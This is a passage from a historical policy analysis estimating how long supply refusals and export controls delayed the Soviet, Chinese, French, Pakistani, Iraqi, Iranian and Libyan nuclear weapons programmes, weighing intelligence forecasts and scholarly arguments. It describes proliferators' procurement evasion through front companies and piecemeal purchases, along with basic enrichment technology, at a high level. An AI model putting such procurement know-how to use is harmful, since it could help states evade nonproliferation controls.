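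That is the time the Soviet Union gained by getting round the embargo. Nobody in the project seems to have estimated the time it lost to the embargo. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor, F-1, was running sixteen months later. Engineers spent part of that time learning to make pure graphite and uranium metal, which they would have had to do however much ore they had. The Soviet Union then took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb, almost the same as the 31 months the United States had taken. The embargo therefore probably delayed the Soviet bomb by at most a year, and perhaps not at all. If Groves had also kept the German stock out of Soviet hands, the delay might have been a year longer. These estimates rest on a second-hand recollection and a comparison of dates, so they can do little more than rule out a delay of many years.

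### Did German scientists save five to ten years?

A much larger estimate appears in a Nuclear Engineering International history of the gas centrifuge, which reports that "some analysts" think German scientists sped up the Soviet weapons effort by perhaps five to ten years through their work on centrifuges and other technology. The article doesn't name these analysts or explain how they reached the estimate.

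Centrifuges can't have saved the Soviet Union any time on its first bomb, which used plutonium and so needed no enrichment. The first Soviet bomb to contain enriched uranium exploded in 1951. The centrifuge breakthrough came in early 1952, according to *Russia’s Uranium Enrichment Complex*, and the first prototype plant opened in 1957. German chemists designed better barriers for gaseous diffusion, but Soviet engineers didn't use them until their second diffusion plant.

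German scientists' clearest contribution to the 1949 Soviet test came at Elektrostal, where Nikolaus Riehl's group worked out how to turn uranium oxide into pure metal. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, written around 1956 after most of the scientists had gone home, says they probably sped up metal production by six to twelve months in 1946. American intelligence officers had questioned returning scientists, so this estimate had better evidence behind it than the unnamed analysts offer. But the scientists had seen only part of the programme. The CIA noted that Soviet-only teams worked on the same problems and seldom shared results with the Germans, so it is hard to know how soon those teams would have succeeded alone.

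The months that Riehl's group saved largely overlap with the year that Kurchatov said the seized oxide saved. The plant at Elektrostal was processing that oxide, and the reactor needed both the oxide and the skill to refine it.

Oleynikov concludes that German resources of every kind saved the Soviet project "up to five years". He includes equipment that the Soviet Union could hardly make then, such as oscilloscopes, electronic components and electro-mechanical calculators. He doesn't show a calculation, but he suggests that without German material the Soviet Union would have needed about the ten years that American intelligence had predicted. The project actually took four years after the war, so most of his five years may reflect the error in that prediction rather than German help. For the first bomb, a saving of one to two years is easier to defend.

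### Moscow withdraws from China

China was more exposed to a refusal than the Soviet Union had been. The Western embargo on China, which began during the Korean War, was much stricter than CoCom's rules for the Soviet bloc, as Galeev and Sastry explain in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. This left the Soviet Union as China's only possible supplier of nuclear plants.

On 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union agreed to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making it. Soviet engineers were helping to build factories to make the bomb material, chiefly a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium complex near Jiuquan. On 20 June 1959, Moscow wrote that it would not send the sample or the data, citing its talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. The following summer it recalled its roughly 1,400 specialists from across the Chinese economy,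 and they took many of their drawings with them.

The main building at Lanzhou was up and much of the Soviet equipment had arrived, while work on the reactor at Jiuquan had barely begun. Chinese planners put Lanzhou first and postponed the reactor. Lanzhou produced its first weapon-grade uranium in January 1964, and China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October that year. The Jiuquan reactor did not start until 1966.

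Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, draws on John Lewis and Xue Litai's history *China Builds the Bomb* to note that China's 1964 test came nine years after the project began and three years ahead of its original target of 1967. He credits General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the scientists from political interference. The Soviet withdrawal may still have delayed the programme, because the original target may have been cautious. If China would have tested in 1962 with Soviet help, the withdrawal delayed the test by two years. In late 1962 Chinese planners set a new target of 1964, or the middle of 1965 at the latest, which they also met.

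American forecasts are a slightly better guide. In December 1960 the US intelligence agencies thought China would most likely hold its first test in 1963, with any date from 1962 to 1964 possible depending on how much help Moscow was giving. The test came about a year after their most likely date. That year is not a measure of the delay, because the analysts made their forecast after the Soviet specialists had left and already had doubts about Soviet help. They also misread the programme. As late as August 1964, even with photographs of the test site, they expected no explosion before the end of the year because they had underestimated Lanzhou and did not think China had enough bomb material.

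The Soviet cut-off began in June 1959 and China exploded its bomb in October 1964, so the delay can't have been more than five years and four months. It was probably much shorter. A sample bomb would have been of little use without bomb material, and Chinese physicists had finished the theoretical design in 1963, before the Lanzhou plant delivered any of that material. The delay therefore depends mostly on how much sooner the plant would have run with Soviet engineers there.

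The Soviet Union's own experience suggests that such a plant would have taken a while to start even with the specialists' help. Its first diffusion plant opened in 1948 with 6,200 machines. According to Oleynikov, moisture turned the uranium gas into a powder that clogged the equipment, and workers replaced nearly 5,000 leaking compressors. The plant still couldn't enrich uranium beyond 75 per cent, and another type of machine had to bring it to 90. By 1960 Soviet engineers knew how to deal with these problems, but Chinese engineers still had to learn. Had the specialists stayed, Lanzhou might have produced weapon-grade uranium in 1961 or 1962.

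This puts the delay at roughly one to three years, but the range is inferred from the order in which the plants were finished, and even one year could easily be too high. The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward also deprived the project of resources in those years. The cut-off may even have helped in one respect, by forcing planners to concentrate on a single route to the bomb.

Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and political campaigns wrecked China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans argues that if China had not finished the bomb by then, it would probably not have had one at the end of the following decade either. On that view, two more years of difficulty at Lanzhou might have delayed the bomb by ten years.

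### The computers refused to France

France first tested an atomic bomb in February 1960. The United States later tried to slow its work on the hydrogen bomb. In April 1964 a presidential directive, National Security Action Memorandum 294, barred American departments from assisting French work on nuclear warheads or long-range delivery systems. The directive covered equipment sales and exchanges between companies as well as government help. Under this policy the United States withheld its most powerful computers, notably the Control Data 6600, from the French atomic energy commission.

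In a hydrogen bomb, radiation from a fission explosion compresses a second stage of fuel. Designers have to calculate how radiation, heat and shock waves move through the device in millionths of a second, and repeat the calculation for each change in the design. A faster computer lets them try more designs in a month. The refusal was one of the reasons President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966, a programme to build up a French computer industry.

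France tested a hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, so a refusal that began in 1964 can't have delayed it by much more than four years. The directive contains no estimate of the delay. China's record suggests that it was small. China also had no access to American computers, yet it tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while France took more than eight years.

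Pierre Billaud, one of the French weapon scientists, later gave a different reason for the slow progress. He said the designers had no workable idea for compressing the second stage until Michel Carayol proposed one in April 1967, and that French leaders recognised its value only after a hint from a British physicist that autumn. The test came sixteen months after Carayol's proposal. If Billaud is right, faster computers could have shortened those sixteen months somewhat, though they might also have helped the designers discard bad ideas earlier.

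This account is consistent with a delay of zero to one year. This estimate is the weakest for the three countries, because it relies on one participant's memory and on a comparison with China, whose weapon scientists were organised quite differently.

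## Pakistan, Iraq and Iran: how long denied equipment held back the bomb

By the 1970s suppliers had begun to agree on what to withhold, and most of the states that wanted a bomb had weaker industries than the Soviet Union or France. Refusals to sell should therefore have caused longer delays than before. Pakistan, Iraq and Iran all depended on foreign machines, metals and designs, and used front companies or middlemen to get what suppliers would not sell them openly.

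### Pakistan's French reprocessing plant

Pakistan's president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, after Pakistan lost a war with India. The following year he began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant, which the French later started building at Chashma. American intelligence expected Pakistan to use the plant to make a bomb. In December 1975 analysts estimated that Pakistan could have a plutonium device as early as 1978 if it had access to such a plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Nationalistic Pakistani Officials Insisted That Their Country had an "Unfettered Right"* (2010), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

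France then reconsidered and proposed changing the design so that the plant would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further separation. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, rejected the change. The French government concluded that he wanted a weapon and cancelled the contract in 1978.

In April 1978 the CIA thought that Pakistani engineers could replace the reprocessing plant with a crude one of their own, but that this might take five years because their skills were rudimentary. That estimate puts the delay to reprocessing at about five years. In the same study, the CIA judged that even a very crude Pakistani bomb was probably many years away, but its analysts didn't know about the centrifuge plant that Pakistan was already equipping.

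Pakistan waited about twenty years for its own supply of plutonium, which came from a heavy-water reactor that started up at Khushab in the late 1990s. France's refusal can explain only part of that delay. The plant at Chashma was the right size for used fuel from Pakistan's power reactor near Karachi, but IAEA inspectors were tracking that fuel, so Pakistan would have had to divert it despite the inspections or openly break its agreement. For a steady supply, it needed a reactor that nobody inspected. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) dates the serious start of that project to 1985 and the start of construction to 1987. By 1985, seven years had passed since the French cancellation, and Pakistan had put enrichment first for most of them.

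Accounts conflict on what became of the Chashma plant. Burr says Pakistan completed it in 1990. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) cites a specialist who described it as an "empty shell" that stayed empty for decades. Either way, the refusal did not delay Pakistan's first bomb, because that bomb used enriched uranium.

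### Kahuta and the two-year estimate

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, while working in the Netherlands. In the mid-1970s he began buying parts for an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Pakistani industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006).

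Khan's agents could buy much of what they needed legally because supplier countries did not yet control dual-use goods such as inverters, the frequency converters that drive centrifuge motors. In 1978 British officials discovered that Pakistan was ordering inverters from the British operations of an American firm, Emerson Electric. They banned further exports and asked other governments to do the same. But at least one shipment had already left, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the machines, so the ban probably caused almost no delay.

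In November 1978 the United States began asking other governments to stop particular sales to Pakistan, and it made about 300 of these formal requests, known as démarches, over the next three years. Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, summed up the results for the US intelligence agencies. Williamson worked for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which had started nearly all the démarches. He estimated that together they had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by about two years. He thought the delay to reprocessing was probably shorter, though harder to judge. He said the controls had not been a serious obstacle in most other areas, including the plant that made uranium hexafluoride gas for the centrifuges.

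The memo lists some of the items that Pakistan failed to get. In 1979 the French government stopped the company Calorstat from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 bellows that Pakistan had ordered. Bellows are thin, flexible joints between the sections of a centrifuge rotor. Swiss officials seized about 500 rotors, the first batch of an order for some 6,500. Norway refused to sell equipment for making zirconium, and West Germany agreed not to export zirconium tubes. Reactor fuel rods need a zirconium alloy casing, and the shortage had almost stopped Pakistan from making fuel outside IAEA safeguards.

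American officials expected Pakistan to get bellows and rotors eventually, but they wanted its few skilled engineers to spend their time making parts that it would otherwise have bought to specification. Buying in secret also took longer and cost more. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) quotes Khan as saying that front companies in places such as Japan and Singapore charged commissions of 15 to 25 per cent.

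Williamson doesn't explain how he arrived at two years, and his agency had an interest in showing that its work had been effective. But he had close access to intelligence on Pakistani purchases, and he admitted where the campaign had achieved little.

Intelligence forecasts provide a partial check. In January 1979 American analysts thought Pakistan could test a uranium bomb by 1983, but more likely in 1984. In June 1981 State Department analysts judged that Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough material for a test until 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Most of the 300 démarches fell between those two forecasts, but the expected date did not move back. The earlier analysts may have already allowed for the controls, or the delay may have been shorter than two years. According to a January 1979 intelligence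 report, export controls could "marginally complicate" the programme, since Pakistan probably already had the critical technology.

It is also unclear when Kahuta first produced enough uranium for a bomb. A note in the National Security Archive collection, based on a book by David Albright, gives 1983. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the White House in June 1986 that Pakistan was now enriching uranium highly enough for one or more devices. Burr, who relies on Feroz Khan's history of the programme, *Eating Grass*, says that Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987. Pakistan was therefore somewhere between a year early and three years late compared with the forecast date of 1984.

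Measuring the delay against a later forecast would overstate it. In July 1982 American intelligence thought Pakistan could have five to ten uranium bombs and as many plutonium bombs by the end of 1986. Those analysts already knew about the démarches, so most of the gap between their forecast and the outcome is their own error. Burr concludes that the Pakistani programme was less efficient than they realised.

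Other causes of delay are easier to set aside in Pakistan's case than in Iraq's or Iran's. Nobody bombed Kahuta, although American officials feared that India or Israel might. In 1984 President Reagan told Zia that enriching uranium above 5 per cent would be as serious as secret reprocessing, but by 1986 Pakistan had gone well past that level. Pakistan did lose time to a technical problem, because Khan had not obtained the Dutch modifications that kept centrifuges from vibrating and crashing, and his team had to work out its own solution.

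Pakistan was not waiting for a bomb design either. State Department analysts thought in June 1981 that it could probably already build a workable device, and the CIA later found signs that China had supplied a proven design. Pakistan therefore had to wait for Kahuta's uranium, so any delay at the plant delayed the bomb by about as much.

Officials in the Carter administration doubted from the start that export controls could stop Kahuta. Arthur Hummel, the US ambassador in Islamabad, wrote in March 1979 that controls without sanctions would only "buy time". Williamson's estimate of a delay of about two years, with one or three also plausible, is consistent with that view and is the best-supported estimate for any of these programmes.

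### Why Iraq chose an old method

Iraq began its secret enrichment programme in 1981, the year Israeli aircraft destroyed its French-supplied Osirak reactor. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the programme's technical leader, compared enrichment methods and recommended electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project. A separator turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends it with a powerful magnet. The uranium-235 atoms are lighter, so they curve more tightly and land in a different collector. The process takes enormous amounts of iron, copper and electricity.

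exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement*, a case study that draws on interviews with Iraqi officials, explains the choice. The technology was largely unclassified, and Iraqi industry could hope to make the equipment. The main parts and the machine tools for making them were not on suppliers' nuclear control lists. Jafar also knew a good deal about magnets from his years in European physics laboratories. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) likewise argued that Iraqi scientists had followed the method best described in published books instead of trying to get round controls on more exotic equipment.

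Controls may therefore have slowed Iraq before it had ordered anything, by steering it to an inefficient method. Once it had chosen that method, they hardly hindered it. Iraq's first production plant, at Tarmiya, needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron for the magnets of its 90 separators. Six European companies sold Iraq more than 5,600 tonnes, including 3,600 for Tarmiya. The Finnish firm Outokumpu delivered about 540 of the 600 tonnes of special copper conductor Iraq had ordered for its production separators.

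Iraqi buyers worried more about arousing suspicion than about being refused a licence. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, but few companies made them. Iraq bought about 40 from seven firms, copied some of them, and imported the components. It chose a slightly lower grade of graphite because the nuclear grade required an export permit.

Many of the delays that exportcontrols.info describes arose in Iraq's own factories. A foreign contractor built a foundry that opened in 1988, but the contract didn't include the know-how to make soft iron of the required quality. The foundry couldn't produce it until June 1990. In the meantime Iraq bought machined pieces in Europe, which must have limited the delay.

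Around the beginning of 1990, Iraq asked Brazil for about five tonnes of low-enriched uranium that was not under IAEA safeguards, and Brazil refused. Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya was supposed to make 10 to 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, or 40 to 50 kilograms from low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's threshold for a bomb is about 27 kilograms of weapon-grade material. At full output, Tarmiya would have needed roughly two to three years to reach that threshold from natural uranium, but only six to eight months with the Brazilian material. The refusal would therefore have delayed Iraq by one to two years if Tarmiya had reached full output, but it never did.

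Iraq also started a centrifuge programme in the late 1980s, which did need equipment and knowledge that suppliers were supposed to guard. Albright describes how Iraq got them. In 1987 it gave H&H Metalform, a German firm with seven employees, a contract worth 27.4 million marks for missile machinery, and bought half the company. H&H later agreed to provide a machine for making centrifuge rotors. In 1989, 22 members of the programme took a training course at the German firm Interatom, where one of them got into a restricted hall and copied the layout of the pipes. The trade embargo that followed the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 finally stopped one important delivery, a machine for winding rotors from carbon fibre, but that embargo applied to the whole country and was imposed because of the invasion.

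Fear of exposure sometimes held Iraq back even when a company was ready to sell. Two German companies offered Iraq a foundry that could cast uranium bomb parts, with equipment priced at about $120 million. Iraqi reviewers turned the offer down because German staff would have learned where the weapons site was. Iraq later bought the equipment piece by piece, using the German offer as a guide.

### How close Iraq was in 1991

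The 1991 war ended Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb, so nobody can compare a forecast with an actual date. Estimates of when Iraq would have had a bomb differ by about three years. A Los Angeles Times commentary of July 1991 reported that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have tested one before the end of that year. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material, or between mid-1992 and mid-1993 if the count starts with the war. Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the IAEA concluded in 1997 that Iraq might have obtained its first bomb from home-made material in 1994 at the earliest.

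The IAEA had the best evidence on Iraq. By October 1997 its inspectors had completed 29 missions, with more than 500 site inspections, and had seized a large store of Iraqi documents (United Nations, 1997). They found that Iraq had developed electromagnetic separation to an industrial scale but had reached only the prototype stage with centrifuges. It had separated only about five grams of plutonium, a tiny fraction of what a bomb needs.

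Hymans thinks even 1994 is too early. Iraq had produced no highly enriched uranium after nearly a decade of work, which he blames on leaders who distrusted and bullied their scientists. He also objects to imagining Iraq working undisturbed until 1994, because that assumes Saddam Hussein would not have invaded Kuwait, when the invasion was consistent with the rest of his rule.

Nobody seems to have estimated how long supply controls delayed an Iraqi bomb, but a rough comparison with Pakistan gives an upper limit on the delay. Pakistan started on centrifuges around 1976 and had enough uranium for a bomb between 1983 and 1987, after seven to eleven years. At that pace, an Iraqi centrifuge programme that began in 1981 would have succeeded between 1988 and 1992, two to six years before the IAEA's date of 1994.

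That comparison overstates the effect of controls, because Khan brought Pakistan a set of stolen designs and Iraq had nothing like them in 1981. If Hymans is right about Iraqi management, a centrifuge programme might have gone just as badly, and the controls would then have caused no delay. The estimated delay therefore ranges from zero to six years. This excludes the effects of the embargo, the bombing and the inspections, which did far more than any licensing rule to keep Iraq from getting a bomb.

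### Iran's refused plants and scarce metals

Supply controls are only one of several things that have slowed Iran, whose programme dates from the mid-1980s. In July 1991 American intelligence correctly judged that Iran was unlikely to have a nuclear capability within ten years. By 2013, according to Hymans, Israeli intelligence had postponed its earliest date for an Iranian bomb to 2015 or 2016.

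During the 1990s the United States persuaded one supplier after another to withdraw from deals with Iran. Argentina cancelled a sale of equipment for processing uranium in 1992, and Russia dropped plans for a centrifuge plant in 1995. In 1997 China gave up building a plant to turn uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Iran kept the designs, built the plant itself at Isfahan and began operating it in 2004.

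How long the loss of the Russian centrifuge plant delayed Iran is uncertain. In the same decade, Russia took four or five years to open the first part of such a plant in China. At that pace, Iran would have had one by about 2000, seven or eight years before it had 3,000 centrifuges running at Natanz. But Russia also agreed in 1995 to finish Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, and didn't connect it to the grid until 2011. If the centrifuge plant had taken as long, losing it would not have delayed Iran at all. IAEA inspectors would also have monitored a Russian plant, so the effect on a bomb is even harder to judge than the effect on enrichment.

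Iran had meanwhile bought centrifuge designs and sample machines from Khan's network in 1987. In 1994 and 1995 it received two containers of parts for the P1, an early Pakistani centrifuge based on a Dutch model. Pakistan had moved on to a better machine, the P2, and Khan was selling off surplus P1 parts. Iran also had drawings of the P2 by 1996.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA inspectors who saw the centrifuges the following February recognised the Dutch design. Albright and Hinderstein say that the network's help, even if it was only drawings and a few components, had let Iran skip many difficult research steps.

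Even so, Iran did not enrich uranium in a full cascade until April 2006, nineteen years after it got the designs. Pakistan had gone from stolen designs to enough uranium for a bomb in about a decade. Export controls account for some of the difference, but Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988 and doesn't seem to have settled on a centrifuge until the mid-1990s. Diplomacy accounts for about two years of the delay, because Iran suspended enrichment for much of the period from late 2003 to early 2006 under agreements with Britain, France and Germany.

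Shortages of special materials probably had their greatest effect on Iran's newer centrifuges. The P2 needs rotors of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy whose export suppliers control. Iranian engineers decided they could not make these rotors and redesigned the machine to use carbon fibre, but high-grade carbon fibre was also hard to get, especially after the United Nations imposed sanctions in 2006. Iran started installing second-generation machines in large numbers at Natanz only in 2013. It told the IAEA that it had not worked on the P2 before 2002, a claim inspectors questioned. By Iran's account, then, the machines took eleven years, but the dates don't show how much of that time it spent looking for materials.

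From about 2009, sabotage, a negotiated agreement and bombing slowed Iran's programme, in addition to supply controls. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000 and gave up most of its enriched stock. It went beyond those limits after the United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025.

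The decisions of Iran's leaders also affected the programme's pace. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted work on weapon design in 2003, and they still judged in early 2025 that it was not building a bomb. A country that can enrich uranium to 60 per cent no longer lacks the essential equipment. There is therefore no sound way to say how many years supply controls have added to the time Iran would need to build a bomb.

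### What the Khan network gave back

Khan created his purchasing network to get round the controls on Pakistan, and from the late 1980s he used it to sell to others. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, argues that Khan's business depended on the controls. The traditional suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. If they had been willing to sell one, Iran and Libya might have bought from them instead of from Khan.

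The network made parts in countries with weak controls, such as Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. It also bought machine tools in Europe, some of which were not good enough to be on the control lists. These tools could still make centrifuge parts because the network supplied detailed manufacturing instructions with them.

Libya was the network's most ambitious customer. In 1985 the CIA thought Libya highly unlikely to get a nuclear weapon within ten years, because the programme had poor leaders, too few trained staff and no coherent plan. In 1997 Libya bought 20 assembled P1 centrifuges from the network, along with parts for about 200 more. It then ordered 10,000 P2 centrifuges, each with roughly 100 different components. A plant of that size could have made enough uranium for more than ten bombs a year. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya drawings for almost every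 part of a Chinese bomb.

Albright and Hinderstein believed that Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the late 2000s if it had carried on. That estimate may be optimistic. In October 2003 the United States and Britain arranged for the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, to be diverted to Italy. When Libya renounced nuclear weapons that December, it had still not received any steel rotor tubes or bellows for the P2s. France and Switzerland had stopped the same kinds of parts on their way to Pakistan more than twenty years earlier. According to Burr, Libya's centrifuge equipment either didn't work or was still in packing crates.

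It is hard to say how much time the network saved its customers. Iran had centrifuge designs for seven years before it received parts in quantity, so the designs alone didn't advance its programme very far. But they had a lasting effect on the controls, because a government can't recover drawings once several countries have copies, whereas it can seize a shipment of rotors and force the buyer to find or make more.

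### Estimates for each programme

Only the two Pakistani figures come from officials who were following a programme at the time. The other ranges are inferences from dates and production figures. A dash means the evidence doesn't support a number. The delays overlap, so the years can't be added together.

| Programme | Item denied | Estimated years | Method | Who estimates | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
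| Soviet Union | Uranium ore | 0–1 | Comparison with the American timetable | No published estimate | Low |
| China | Soviet engineers and a sample bomb | 1–3 | Order in which the plants were ready | No published estimate | Low |
| France | Large American computers | 0–1 | A participant's account and comparison with China | No published estimate | Very low |
| Pakistan | French reprocessing plant | About 5 for reprocessing, 0 for the first bomb | Time needed to build a substitute | CIA, April 1978 | Low for reprocessing, high for the bomb |
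| Pakistan | Centrifuge parts | About 2 | Official judgement based on intelligence about purchases | Williamson | Medium |
| Iraq | Centrifuge technology | 0–6 | Pakistan's pace applied to Iraq | No published estimate | Very low |
| Iraq | Low-enriched uranium from Brazil | 1–2, if Tarmiya had reached full output | Planned output with and without the material | Calculated from exportcontrols.info figures | Low |
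| Iran | Russian centrifuge plant | 0–8 for enrichment, – for a bomb | Pace of other Russian projects | No published estimate | Very low |
| Iran | Maraging steel and carbon fibre | – | – | No published estimate | – |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts seized in 2003 | – | Libya gave up the programme | No published estimate | – |

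## Whether supply controls or something else slowed the later nuclear programmes

Most states that set out to build a bomb after 1970 failed, and those that succeeded usually took much longer than earlier ones. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), counted 17 "dedicated" projects, in which a government had decided to build a bomb rather than just keep the option open. He measured the time from that decision to the first successful test or, where there was no test, to when the state had usable weapons. The seven projects begun before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten begun since, three succeeded, in about seventeen years on average. Six ended without a bomb, and Iran's was unresolved when he wrote.

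Supply controls may not explain the ten extra years that later programmes took, even though suppliers drew up their control lists in the same decade that the slowdown began. Hymans blames political interference with scientists for the slowdown. Scott Kemp, who studied the history of the gas centrifuge, thinks that controls on centrifuges had largely stopped working by the 1980s.

### Why the ten-year gap is not the delay

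The average of seventeen years comes from only three projects, with South Africa taking 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Without North Korea the average would be 11.5 years, and without South Africa 23.5. The average also depends on Hymans's end dates. He counts Pakistan's project until 1990, although it had enough uranium for a bomb sometime between 1983 and 1987. He counts North Korea's until its 2009 test because the 2006 test failed. With 1985 and 2006 as the end dates, the average falls to just under fifteen years. North Korea had also frozen its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 under an agreement with the United States, so diplomacy accounts for some of its 29 years. None of these adjustments removes the trend Hymans found, which he notes also appears in other lists of weapons projects.

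The later states also differed from the earlier ones in ways unrelated to export licences. Most of the early projects were in industrial countries with strong universities, while most of the later ones were in developing countries. The fastest early project, the American one, also took place during a world war. Libya would have needed longer than Britain even if suppliers had sold it everything it asked for, so some of the ten years would have occurred without controls.

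But the effect of controls could also be larger than ten years, because late starters had advantages the pioneers lacked. By 1970 much of the basic science was public. All the later states except Libya and North Korea had run at least a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialised countries would find it easy to make nuclear bombs. Two former American weapons officials, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, wrote in 2009 that a well-industrialised country could make one in under three years. If a later state would have needed four years without controls but took seventeen, there are thirteen years of delay to explain.

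The averages also leave out every project that failed. South Korea abandoned its project in 1978, after American pressure had stopped it from buying a French reprocessing plant. If that refusal turned a likely success into a failure, it had a large effect that an average of the successes leaves out. The early projects also faced refusals, since suppliers had withheld ore from the Soviet Union, engineers from China and computers from France. The ten-year gap is therefore a difference between two groups of states that both faced refusals.

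### Leaders who get in their scientists' way

Hymans argues that a weapons project runs well when its leaders respect the professional independence of its scientists and engineers. That means giving them enough resources, letting them control their own work and winning their commitment, usually through national pride. Whether leaders do this depends largely on the state's institutions, which Hymans describes using two terms from the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and habits keep politicians out of technical decisions, while in a "neopatrimonial" state, one powerful man and his followers can interfere with anything, and officials expect them to. Neopatrimonial leaders interfere more when they want the bomb more.

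*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* gives an extreme example from Argentina, which is not among the 17 because it never had a weapons project. In 1948 President Juan Perón put Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, in charge of a secret attempt to control nuclear fusion. Perón announced success to the world, but Richter had misread his own experiment. By then Perón had lost the support of Argentina's own physicists, who could have warned him.

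Hymans argues that money doesn't explain the slowdown. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and failed. In 1990 dollars, average income per head at the start of the programme was $3,773 in the states that built a bomb and $5,520 in the states that failed. He doesn't think the choice of material explains the slowdown either, because states have succeeded with both uranium and plutonium. India fits his theory well. It was poor, but it had inherited a strong civil service, and its scientists exploded a device ten years after the project began. They also had separated plutonium when they started, unlike any other state on his list.

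*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. The reviewers accepted that there had been a slowdown and that bad management was one cause. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, was less convinced by the link between management and the type of state. He noted that the Soviet Union was neopatrimonial when it built its bomb, yet its project was the second fastest in history. The United States had the fastest project, but it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann added that case studies can show that management matters without showing how much it matters compared with other causes. He did not think the evidence supported Hymans's claim that his theory explains at least as much as export controls do.

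Gaurav Kampani, then a doctoral student at Cornell University, objected to the account of Iraq. Saddam Hussein left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Kampani blamed the technical leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who kept his teams from talking to one another and insisted on a component of his own choosing over the proven American design. He also blamed Iraq's weak industry and shortage of technicians, and asked why the same regime had managed to build missiles and chemical weapons.

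Hymans replied that institutions influence a programme's outcome but don't determine it, so a gifted manager such as China's Nie Rongzhen can overcome bad ones. He also conceded that his index was crude and that he put little weight on it. The exception for gifted managers makes his theory more believable but harder to test, because he can credit an exceptional manager when a badly governed state succeeds and blame its institutions when it fails.

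### Were the controls feeble before the 1990s?

Hymans rejects controls as the main cause because projects had already been slowing down for two decades by the early 1990s. He says everyone agrees that the non-proliferation treaty's safeguards, inspections and export bans were "quite feeble" until then. The IAEA and Western intelligence agencies didn't know about Iraq's huge secret programme until the 1991 war.

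The Iraqi case shows that inspectors could miss a secret programme. It is weaker evidence on whether suppliers could refuse a buyer they already suspected. Suppliers had trigger lists from the 1970s, and in 1978 France cancelled the reprocessing plant it was building in Pakistan. The lists left out most dual-use goods until 1992, so Iraq could buy thousands of tonnes of iron for its magnets. Hymans's argument therefore holds for machine tools and metals, but less well for whole plants.

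Shortages of parts and materials also delayed particular tasks. Pakistan ran short of zirconium for reactor fuel, Libya lacked rotor tubes and bellows, and Iran had to redesign a centrifuge because it could not make the steel rotors.

Much of the delay that Hymans counts came after 1992, when even he would accept that controls were stronger. Seventeen of North Korea's 29 years came after that date, as did eleven of the 33 years Libya spent before giving up. But by 1992 North Korea had already been at work for twelve years and Libya for twenty-two, well above the early average of seven, so Hymans's point about timing still partly holds.

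Pakistan gives the best idea of how much supply controls slowed the later programmes. By Hymans's count, its project took eleven years longer than the average early project. Williamson's 1981 estimate of a two-year delay to enrichment is less than a fifth of that difference. Refusals to supply Pakistan later in the 1980s may have lengthened the delay, but to account for most of the difference they would have to have delayed the project several times as long as the earlier refusals did.

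### A machine that fifteen people could build

Hymans thinks the later states were bad at a hard task. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the task had become much easier, and that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that suppliers can control.

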